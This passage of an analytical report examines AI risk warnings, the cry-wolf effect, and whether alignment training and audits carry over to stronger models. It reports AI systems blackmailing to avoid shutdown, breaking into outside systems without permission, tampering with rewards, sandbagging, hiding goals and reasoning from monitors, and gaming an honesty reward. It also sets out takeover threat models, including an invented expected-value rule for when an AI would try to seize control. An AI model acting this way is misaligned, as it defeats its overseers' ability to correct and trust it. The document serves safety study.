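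They also asked people what a false alarm was. The most common kind of answer described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and some of these people talked about being lied to. Many people therefore already distinguish between a precaution that turned out to be unnecessary and a false claim.

Later evidence suggests otherwise. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four online surveys of 4,162 adults in the southeastern US. The false-alarm ratio in the respondents' counties averaged almost 90%, but they guessed about 39%. The actual ratio didn't predict whether they had acted on a past warning, and people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. Asked how they would react to a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings, and 44%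 said they would be more critical of them. The feelings that changed most were relief and gratitude.

This study disagrees with the earlier survey, and not just because it was too small to find the effect. Its published results imply that a false-alarm ratio ten points higher went with anything from a 6% fall to a 15% rise in the odds of acting, a range that excludes the earlier survey's 18% fall. The southeastern respondents were recalling older events, and about 30% of them lived in counties where every warning had been false, which is a rather extreme setting.

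According to the literature reviews in both papers, most research on hurricanes, floods and other hazards had found no cry-wolf effect. Another study of tornadoes found that missed events also reduced trust in the weather service. Someone who withholds a warning to protect their credibility can therefore still lose it if the danger is real.

### Air traffic controllers and pilots

Professionals may react differently from the public. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, studied an alarm that warns controllers when two aircraft may soon pass too close to each other. Of the 497 alerts they examined in radar records from five American facilities, 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts didn't ignore true alerts more often or respond to them more slowly, and aircraft there didn't come too close more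 often. Controllers had often dealt with the problem before the alarm went off.

Five facilities aren't many for this kind of comparison. The likely explanation for the result is that the controllers were watching the same aircraft on their own screens, so they could check an alert quickly and didn't depend on it. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) got a different result with student pilots in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*. The students did a task similar to flying while an alarm system monitored other traffic. As false alerts became more common, the students complied with the alarm less and did better at the flying task. They seem to have moved their attention to where it was more useful, which was sensible except when an alert was real.

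The controllers' result may not hold when a much larger share of alarms is false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in West African upper airspace to be false. A monitor looking for rare misbehaviour by an AI model could easily produce a similar share of false alarms.

A warning about an unreleased AI model is harder to check than a tornado warning or a conflict alert. Residents can look at the sky and controllers can look at the radar, but most people can't access the model, so they must decide whether to trust the company that built it. This is some reason to expect a stronger cry-wolf effect for AI, though the weather and aviation studies can't show how strong.

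### GPT-2: "too dangerous to release"

The false alarm people most often bring up against AI companies dates from February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI released only a much smaller version because it worried that people might use the technology to produce fake news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abuse.

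OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected other researchers to be able to reproduce the model, and hoped mainly to give people time to discuss the implications.

Howard (2019) reports in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that most academic researchers in the field reacted badly to OpenAI withholding GPT-2, complaining that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to generate hype. Howard thought the model did show something important, but was unsure about withholding it. Howard estimated that reproducing it would cost about $100,000. Withholding it would therefore give defenders a couple of months to prepare, but it wouldn't stop a government that wanted to flood an election with disinformation, and it would keep the tool away from small groups trying to resist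 such a government.

The press made the warning much stronger. The Next Web complained about headlines describing an AI too dangerous to release, when OpenAI's representatives said they didn't know the model to be dangerous but weren't completely sure it was safe. The site partly blamed OpenAI, whose email to journalists had mixed news of one model with general worries about AI-written text. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, objected that journalists had seen the results in advance while no researcher he knew of had seen the large model.

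OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, with larger versions in May and August. By August, OpenAI had found no attempts at malicious use, and other people had reproduced the model. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that some researchers admired the precaution, while others considered it a publicity stunt. Some critics of the decision still thought it might set a useful precedent. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, said the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and had to start creating them.

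OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", while admitting that it couldn't be aware of every threat. Its research partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. But readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the version already available, so releasing it seemed to add little risk.

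Judging by what OpenAI wrote, delaying the full release of GPT-2 for nine months was a precaution that probably proved unnecessary. The downside was fairly small, since GPT-2 was a research model. The record contains no evidence that OpenAI made a false claim. OpenAI's warning was also partly about later models, since it wrote in August 2019 that the issues with large models would grow over time.

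People were still arguing about the GPT-2 release seven years later, when AbuAssar (2026) posted an old article about it on the discussion site Hacker News in June 2026 under the title *GPT-2*. One commenter thought the caution had been fair in 2019, when nobody knew what good text generation would lead to, but called the more recent warning about Claude Mythos a marketing gimmick. Another asked what a company could publish that people would accept as genuine, and someone replied that it was almost impossible.

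A few comments can't show how common this attitude is, but they do illustrate that a warning may lose credibility because of how others retell it, which is a problem for anyone applying the alarm rule. OpenAI carefully hedged its warning about GPT-2, but many people remember a flat statement that the model was too dangerous.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the charge of hype

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave the model only to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their software. This programme, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models.

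Some people were immediately suspicious of the Mythos announcement. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a commentator who said it "smells overhyped to me" and objected that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. This is a fair complaint about any withheld model, because withholding it prevents most people from checking whether the precaution is justified. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin responded to the charge that he had been too alarmist in an early video about the model, and put the chance that people had overstated its abilities at 50/50.

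At least one outside group, the AI Security Institute, was able to test Claude Mythos Preview. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the institute found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks and called the model a step up from earlier ones.

Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's launch had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) explains much of this disagreement. Some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger one Anthropic's partners received. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, which made a real advance look like hype.

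Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index, which mostly measures the ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations were also spending much more on looking for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones. In curl, which is heavily audited, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities weren't just hype, and that making them widely available would probably have forced defenders to fix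 flaws much faster.

So Anthropic had good grounds for about half of its warning, and the rest was unproven. The lack of a catastrophe isn't much evidence against the warning, because the company had restricted the model and its partners were fixing flaws. Models also broke into real companies' systems during tests that summer, which makes it harder to dismiss the whole worry about hacking as marketing.

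The restriction may have cost Anthropic a lot of sales. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had held Mythos back for four months. A warning is usually more believable when it costs the speaker money. But a company might accept a delay if the publicity were valuable enough, so the cost alone doesn't show whether the warning was sincere. Outside tests are better evidence because they help show whether the warning was true.

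### The warnings of autumn 2026

By autumn, several employees of AI companies were warning about much more than hacking. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an article for the campaign group Pull The Plug, attacks two such warnings from Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned because he feared that AI would wipe out humanity, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, gave a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within about ten years. Jones writes that none of the older warnings about lost jobs and loss of control has come true, and treats all of these warnings, old and new, as self-promotion.

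That is a weak argument against Hubinger. If the risk were 10% over ten years and spread evenly, there would be a 99% chance of getting through the first year unharmed, so a quiet year is almost no evidence against the estimate. By Hubinger's figure, even a quiet decade would be the most likely outcome. But a track record can't do much to support such a forecast either, so Jones is right to ask for the evidence and reasoning behind it. Jones also wrote that there was no evidence of AI improving itself, and a month later Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated research.

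In November, Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) relayed a report by the news site Axios, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. What happened with GPT-2 is very weak evidence about a model this much stronger, though readers who remember similar headlines about GPT-2 might understandably dismiss the new warning. A better reason for doubt is that outsiders can't examine the models or question the unnamed employees.

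No published survey or experiment seems to test whether earlier warnings about AI have made people less likely to believe or act on new ones. Roose's remark is still an impression, and so are claims that the effect is imaginary. An opinion poll might not settle the question. In the 2015 tornado survey, people in areas with more false alarms acted on warnings less often but did not report more false alarms, so people might also respond less to AI warnings without showing it in what they say about them.

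### Flags that reviewers dismissed

In at least one documented case, people at an AI company wrongly dismissed a monitor's flags. The case concerned flaws, such as rewards for cheating, in training environments (the practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error).

Anthropic uses automated monitors to look for such flaws, and a person then decides whether each flag is right. By spring 2026, the company was producing new environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It also flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use, for problems that ranged from rewarding cheating to being broken. It put the flagged environments back into use only after someone had fixed them.

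Anthropic later found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. It hasn't published how many correct flags were dismissed or how often the monitors were wrong.

Dismissing flags by default would have been a poor policy here, because the flaws weren't rare. If 10% of environments are flawed, and a monitor catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the sound ones, about 47% of its flags are correct. The monitor in the earlier example was far more accurate, but only 1% of its flags on the weak model were correct because real problems were much rarer.

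The mistakes could also do serious harm, and checking a flag twice takes very little effort by comparison. The model that Anthropic deliberately trained in 80 flawed environments attacked outside systems in simulations, tampered with its own reward, and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader.

The published account doesn't establish that this was a cry-wolf effect. Reviewers may have grown used to false flags, but they may also have had too many flags to read or misunderstood a technical problem. It is equally unclear why OpenAI staff let a hacking test continue after the alert of 27 June. Anthropic did act on a warning in February, throwing away three days of training after it noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and padding its answers with disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty.

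Anthropic is now making flags harder to dismiss, and expects its staff to work with the people who build the environments to make the monitors more precise. The stricter rule should catch some mistakes immediately, but each false flag will also take reviewers more work, so the rule will be much easier to maintain if the monitors improve too.

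## Do lessons from weak models carry over to strong ones?

When developers fix a problem such as a flawed training environment, they hope the fix will also help with later models. That hope is reasonable if strong models mostly fail in ways that weaker ones already have, but much less so if the worst failures can't appear until a model is strong enough to do permanent damage, because by then it may be too late to correct anything.

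### The argument that the decisive test comes too late

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the best-known case against relying on lessons from weak models in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, divides the future at the point where some AI system, or group of systems, becomes able to kill everyone or to resist correction. Developers have to align AI before that point, and the alignment must still hold afterwards. The argument has four premises:

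- A failure after this point is permanent, so nobody can learn from it.
- All safe tests take place earlier, on AI that sees no realistic option of taking over.
- What an AI does without that option is poor evidence of what it would do with it, unless a well-tested theory connects the two situations.
- Nobody has such a theory.

If all four are true, alignment methods have to work the first time, in conditions where nobody could test them beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that engineers occasionally manage this, but only with robust tools and strong theories, which Yudkowsky and Soares think AI research lacks.

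They compare the problem to deciding whether to make a co-worker, Bob, dictator of a country. Someone could first make Bob the mock dictator of a town, but Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could still remove him. His good behaviour in the town would be weak evidence of what he would do if he commanded an army.

Developers could try to trick a weak model into believing it can take over, and train it not to. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this only trains a model that is easy to fool. A stronger model that had built a real escape route and understood it in detail would be in a noticeably different position. The incidents of 2026 complicate this reply slightly, because Mythos 5 mostly treated real systems as simulated while attacking them. Quite strong models can evidently misjudge which options are real, so fake options may remain a useful test for longer than Yudkowsky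 and Soares expect.

The argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap in ability. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1 and a failed attempt at −4, because people would shut it down. It should try only if its chance of success is above 80%. If that chance rises steadily from 1% to 79% over several generations, nobody sees an attempt. The next generation tries, and probably succeeds. (These numbers are invented.)

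An AI with less to lose would act sooner. If it loses only 0.1 by failing, perhaps because its developers will soon replace it anyway, it should try once its chance of success passes about 9%. A commenter on *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* grants that an AI might gamble on a 10% chance, which would give people a warning, but thinks an AI with a 95% chance would still be in a significantly new situation.

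So far, models have not been patient. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took large risks for information that couldn't have improved their scores. This is mildly good news about how early failures will show up, although those agents were trying to finish a task and weren't planning a takeover.

### Which premises the critics reject

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied to an earlier version of the argument. He accepted that there will be one critical try but argued that researchers can learn much about alignment beforehand. They can build small examples of alignment failures and study deception before any model is dangerous. Training also continues as a model becomes more intelligent, so developers don't train it at a low level of intelligence and then jump to a high one.

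Christiano also doubted that an AI could hide its abilities until it was ready to take over. Training rewards impressive work, so it should select against models that hold back, and people should see slightly less impressive systems before any that could take over. This is a good argument that models won't hide their abilities, but it is weaker when applied to intentions, because a model can do impressive work and still conceal its goals.

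Christiano stated most of these disagreements without arguing for them. He thought powerful AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. He also thought companies could probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it in time. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about whether the science could make progress.

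In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano estimated a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. A commenter asked what "break down" could mean when current models already misbehave. Christiano answered that a method breaks down when developers can't use it to get competitive work from an AI without the AI taking over.

Christiano now doubts that watching the methods fail will show how to fix them. He says "nothing interesting or conceptually surprising" has to change between a model that hacks Hugging Face for reward and one that tries to take over the US government. The milder failure is already visible, but observing it hasn't led to a solution. Developers can penalise the bad behaviour they find, but the resulting model could still seek reward and try harder to avoid the penalty.

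In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI says it expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It also thinks releasing models gradually gives society time to adapt. It had once expected human-level AI to arrive in a sudden jump, and held back GPT-2 partly as practice for that moment.

Gradual release reveals problems that a company would miss, because users try things its testers didn't think of. But OpenAI profits from releasing models, and it chooses how big each step is. Learning from release also doesn't help with the risks of a model that only its developer uses, such as the research model in the Hugging Face attack.

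In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject a different assumption, that a very capable AI will become very powerful as a result. They argue that people and organisations decide what an AI may control and adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, while laws and working practices change along the way. They expect that an AI will have to perform well in less important work before anyone gives it a critical job.

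This is a fair description of how a hospital or an airline might behave. It fits the security incidents of 2026 less well, because the models entered systems they had no permission to use. The damage was limited, and the companies changed their procedures, so the incidents also support the claim that institutions adapt. But Yudkowsky and Soares distrust good behaviour in less important work as evidence, and a model can pass earlier tests while its inclinations remain almost unknown.

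One can also accept all four premises and be less confident in the conclusion. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* calls an AI takeover plausible, but argues that Yudkowsky's estimate of more than 98% doesn't stand up to scrutiny. This seems right. Without a theory of how behaviour changes, developers can't be confident either way about whether alignment will carry over. To get to 98%, Yudkowsky and Soares need separate reasons to expect failure. Even a 20% chance of failure, though, would be an excellent reason not to rely on the methods.

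### The dispute over sudden abilities

If abilities grow smoothly, people are more likely to see a weak version of a dangerous ability before a strong one. In 2022 and 2023, researchers argued about whether abilities grow smoothly, using models much weaker than today's.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not predict it. Arithmetic was a common example. Small versions of GPT-3, a 2020 model, almost never added three-digit numbers correctly, while the largest did so about 80% of the time.

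In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of these jumps came from how answers were scored. Suppose an answer consists of ten symbols, the model gets each one right with probability p, and its errors are independent. The chance of a fully correct answer is p¹⁰, which is about 0.1% when p is 50%, 11% when p is 80%, 60% when p is 95% and 90% when p is 99%. The model's accuracy on each symbol can therefore improve steadily while its score for fully correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply.

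In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. When GPT-3 models received partial credit for arithmetic, the sudden jumps in their scores mostly became smooth improvements.

Schaeffer and colleagues were probably right about many of the early examples, but that is only partly reassuring for safety, because the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters for a dangerous task. An attack with ten necessary steps fails if the model gets only nine right. If one release manages each step 80% of the time and the next manages 95%, the success rate for the whole attack rises from 11% to 60%, with no model in between to serve as a warning.

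Something like this may have happened between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, when the number of complete exploits in ExploitBench rose about fiftyfold. Partial credit for intermediate steps can help testers anticipate such a jump, but they can only award it for steps they know about. If a model finds a completely new route to the same harm, partial credit on the old route may give them no warning.

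Averages can also hide a jump. If a benchmark has 100 equally weighted tasks and a model goes from never completing one of them to always completing it, the average rises by one percentage point, and a slight decline on other tasks could cancel that rise. Someone who saw only the average would then miss the change, even though that task might be the dangerous one.

### Alignment training across different situations

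In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) separates two problems. The first is whether a method that works on a weak model also works on a strong one, which developers can largely check by testing the strong model itself. The second is whether good behaviour on safe inputs carries over to "dangerous inputs", his term for situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue. Developers can't safely check this directly. Most experiments on alignment training examine a milder version of the second problem, by training a model in one kind of safe situation and testing it in another.

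Anthropic had an early failure of this kind with Claude 4. The model's safety training consisted mostly of conversations without tool use, which had been enough for earlier models used mainly for chat. But in fictional dilemmas where they had tools, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) largely attributes this behavior to the shortage of tool use in the safety training.

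Yudkowsky and Soares could point out that a method failed when conditions changed. Christiano could reply that the failure appeared in a fictional test, where Anthropic could study it and improve the training. Both would be right, but Christiano's point holds only because the model couldn't do irreversible harm.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried different kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. They tested the model on dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

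| Extra training | Approximate amount of text | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same, with better ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advising users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The last result is the most striking. In the training, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, whereas in the test the model faces the dilemma itself and can act. Yet this training matched the best result from training on the lookalike dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better on a separate automated audit.

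Training on dilemmas similar to the test improved the test score but didn't reduce misbehaviour in the separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had some of this training. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

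Misbehaviour after training depended heavily on the quality of the model's explanations. To make the advice examples, Claude drafted an answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The misbehaviour rate was 1% with the rewriting and 19% without it.

Other indirect methods also helped. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In separate runs, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary chat exercises helped a little, although the model never needed the tools.

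This is good evidence that some alignment training carries over to quite different situations. Memorising the test is a less likely explanation, because the advice examples look so unlike the test. But the experiments mostly used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale.

Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the blackmail test. Later models still broke into outside systems during tests. This is consistent with the experiments, since Kutasov and colleagues had said their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that encourage cheating. But it shows that a zero on one behaviour test doesn't rule out serious misbehaviour of another kind.

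### Why the same training can have different results

Training examples don't fully determine what a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on the same examples could adopt different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents described.

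So a developer can't assume that examples that worked on one model will teach the next one the same thing, because the next model has usually been trained on different text beforehand. But developers can use that earlier text to influence what the model learns from the examples, and Li and colleagues substantially reduced misbehaviour in agents this way.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tests transfer to larger models more directly. In the study, AI agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce ten known failures, including deception, excessive agreement with users and compliance with harmful requests. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method and trained a model for about half an hour.

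The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in longer audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. This is encouraging for failures that researchers can already measure. But a model 4.7 times as large isn't necessarily capable of new kinds of harm. All ten failures also had public benchmarks, so the result is little help with a failure that nobody has thought to measure.

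This debate isn't settled within Anthropic either. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had reported their successes seven months earlier, but the two accounts are compatible because they picked out the methods that carried over best, while Lindsey describes what often happens. Someone who read only about the successes would probably be too optimistic about an arbitrary new training method.

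Lindsey also describes how a common way for developers to find problems, reading what a model writes while it reasons, is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Written reasoning that shows no problems is therefore weaker evidence about these models than it was about their predecessors.

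In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2025) thought most current models were "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

### Forecasting behaviour that hasn't appeared yet

Rare behaviour is one area where researchers have made numerical forecasts and checked them. Jones and colleagues forecast it by extrapolating from the riskiest test queries.

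Give each query a score equal to its chance of drawing out the bad behaviour, and let Q(n) be the score that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. It is roughly the worst that a user should expect to find among n queries. For large n, Jones and colleagues assume that

−ln Q(n) = A × n⁻ᵏ

where A and k are constants. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. In practice, they convert the probabilities so that this relationship becomes a straight line, fit the line to the ten highest values in the test, and extend it.

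For example, suppose Q(100) is one in a million and Q(1,000) is one in 10,000. Then −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Each further tenfold increase in queries cuts it by another third, to about 6.1 at 10,000 queries and 4.1 at 100,000, so Q rises to about 0.2% and then 1.7%. A test of 1,000 queries in which even the worst one almost always gets a refusal can therefore lead to a forecast that the worst of 100,000 will work about once in 60 attempts.

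In their main misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues asked models for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among as many as 90,000. Across all settings, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual result 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

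They also forecast whether a model would choose to seek power, preserve itself or copy itself elsewhere in multiple-choice questions, varying the instructions that set up the model for a particular job. Their forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points on questions where no instructions in the test had made the bad choice the more likely one. These are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. Multiple-choice answers are also a limited guide to what a model does when it can act freely.

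These forecasts are a success for learning from small samples, but forecasting a stronger model would require a similar pattern that holds across models. Such patterns can be fragile, like the apparent law linking evaluation awareness to model size.

Adversaries are a further problem because they change their queries once they learn what works. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast while people are using the model. That would catch some of these changes, but it works only for harms that a developer can tolerate happening.

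### Which lessons last, and what would change people's minds

Lessons about what causes misconduct seem most likely to carry over to stronger models. OpenAI and Anthropic, working with different models, both found that rewarding a model for exploiting its environment can make it more willing to do so in other settings. There is no obvious reason why greater ability would weaken this effect, and developers can act on the finding by removing those rewards. Exact rates of misconduct are less likely to carry over, since they have both risen and fallen across Claude models.

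Yudkowsky and Soares would be hard to persuade with more evidence of good behaviour, since any safe test takes place before the point they care about. That makes their position hard to refute, which is a reason to be suspicious of very high confidence in it. But their premise that nobody has a well-tested theory could prove false. Researchers could write down how they expect a stronger model to behave in unfamiliar situations, including some where the obvious guess is wrong, then train the model and check. If the predictions were right for several generations in a row, the premise would be much weaker, although some doubt about the final step would remain.

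ARC is trying to develop a theory of this kind, which would explain mechanically why a network behaves as it does and so predict when that behaviour will change. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives. He thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months if the approach fails.

By contrast, Christiano would doubt existing methods more if capable models learned to do whatever training rewards, regardless of how developers set it up. Attempts to shape what models learn would then probably all fail together. A severe failure with no milder form in any earlier model would count against both Christiano's 2022 reply and OpenAI's policy of learning from each release. The incidents of 2026 aren't quite failures of this kind, because Anthropic had already seen milder forms of the same faults.

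Narayanan and Kapoor should become less confident if organisations start giving AI control of critical systems without first testing it in less important work, or if a model takes such control and people can't quickly get it back.

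## How can procedures be kept sensitive to new kinds of behaviour?

Developers can't write a test for a behaviour nobody has thought of, but they can measure how much their existing tests miss and organise testing so that someone is likely to notice when a model does something odd.

### Models with a known flaw

A medical laboratory can check a test for a disease by running it on a positive control, which is a sample from someone who has the disease. If the result is negative, something is wrong with the test. In an AI audit, the positive control is a model that researchers have trained to misbehave. Without one, auditors can't tell whether a clean result came from a good audit or from one that can't detect anything.

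In a 2025 experiment led by Samuel Marks of Anthropic, four teams investigated a model that researchers had given a hidden goal of reward hacking, and three found the goal. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI agent solved the same problem 13% of the time. The agent tended to fixate on its early guesses. Combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%.

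Testing an audit on a single flawed model can't show how well it would find other flaws. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 flawed models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and was also trained not to admit to it. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and had ten guesses at the flaw each time.

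The agent found the flaw in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58% with the best tool. How the researchers trained the flaw into the model mattered about as much. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest. On the hardest group, most tools made it do worse than chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark built on one kind of training could create false confidence, since nobody knows which kind produces models most like future frontier models.

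These detection rates determine how much a clean audit lowers the chance of a hidden flaw. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having one, and the audit never finds a flaw in a sound model. A clean result lowers that chance to 30% if the audit catches 58% of flaws, but only to 44% if it catches 22%. These estimates are optimistic, because the agent in *AuditBench* knew there was a flaw to find.

Anthropic has tried positive controls on its pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues ran a lighter version of the audit on five models, three of which had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who plays a similar role in the company's real audits, then classified all five models correctly within two hours.

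The automated auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had also flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but they got lost among thousands of other results until Bowman read the transcripts with the highest scores. The saboteurs made no effort to hide, which made the test easier, but even the two harmless models behaved more erratically than Anthropic's released ones, which made it harder than usual.

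Auditors did much worse at spotting models that deliberately scored below their ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team had to identify which of five models were doing this. It classified one model correctly, catching one of the two underperformers but wrongly flagging the three other models. In a second round with more methods, it classified two correctly. The auditors had 240 hours of working time in total, so this kind of check takes a lot of work.

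Positive controls are most likely to become routine if developers keep using the same flawed models, because staff would adjust the audit until it caught those models every time. A separate team could prevent this by making new flawed models for each audit and not telling the auditors whether any of the models they audit are flawed.

### Planted cases for human reviewers

Transcript reviewers need a similar check, because people often miss things they rarely see. Many airports deal with this by projecting images of guns, knives and bombs onto the X-rays of passengers' bags. When a security officer presses the alarm button, the system immediately shows whether the threat was a planted image.

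Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million planted images at a European airport, where about 2.9% of bags had one. Officers who caught more of the planted images also did better when testers tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. About 100 images were enough to measure an officer's skill reasonably well, but only if the images were hard enough that officers caught fewer than 90% on average, so planted cases can saturate too.

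An AI developer could mix known examples of misbehaviour into the transcripts its staff read. At the airport's rate, a reviewer would have to read about 3,400 transcripts to see 100 planted ones, which is practical for short transcripts but not for logs of a 30-hour run. It may be more useful to plant known flaws among the cases that monitors flag. Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags on flawed training environments. The company could measure how often this happens by regularly sending environments with known flaws through the same review.

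Officers can also learn to recognise planted images. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022) had 51 officers rate 600 images. About a third looked artificial or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on a small purse. An officer who looks for these flaws could score well without getting better at finding weapons. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaces at least 10% of its images every year. AI reviewers would probably find transcripts from real incidents harder to recognise than invented ones.

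### Predictions written down before testing

Test results are easy to explain after seeing them. If staff write down what they expect before the test, and agree how large a surprise will trigger an investigation, they can't quietly treat an odd result as normal. A surprisingly good result should count too, because the test may have stopped working or the model may have recognised that it was being tested.

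OpenAI has tried this with a method called deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then wrote the next reply, and an AI grader counted the replies that showed each kind of misbehaviour. The researchers used these counts to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways, and finalised the forecasts before looking at what it had done in real use.

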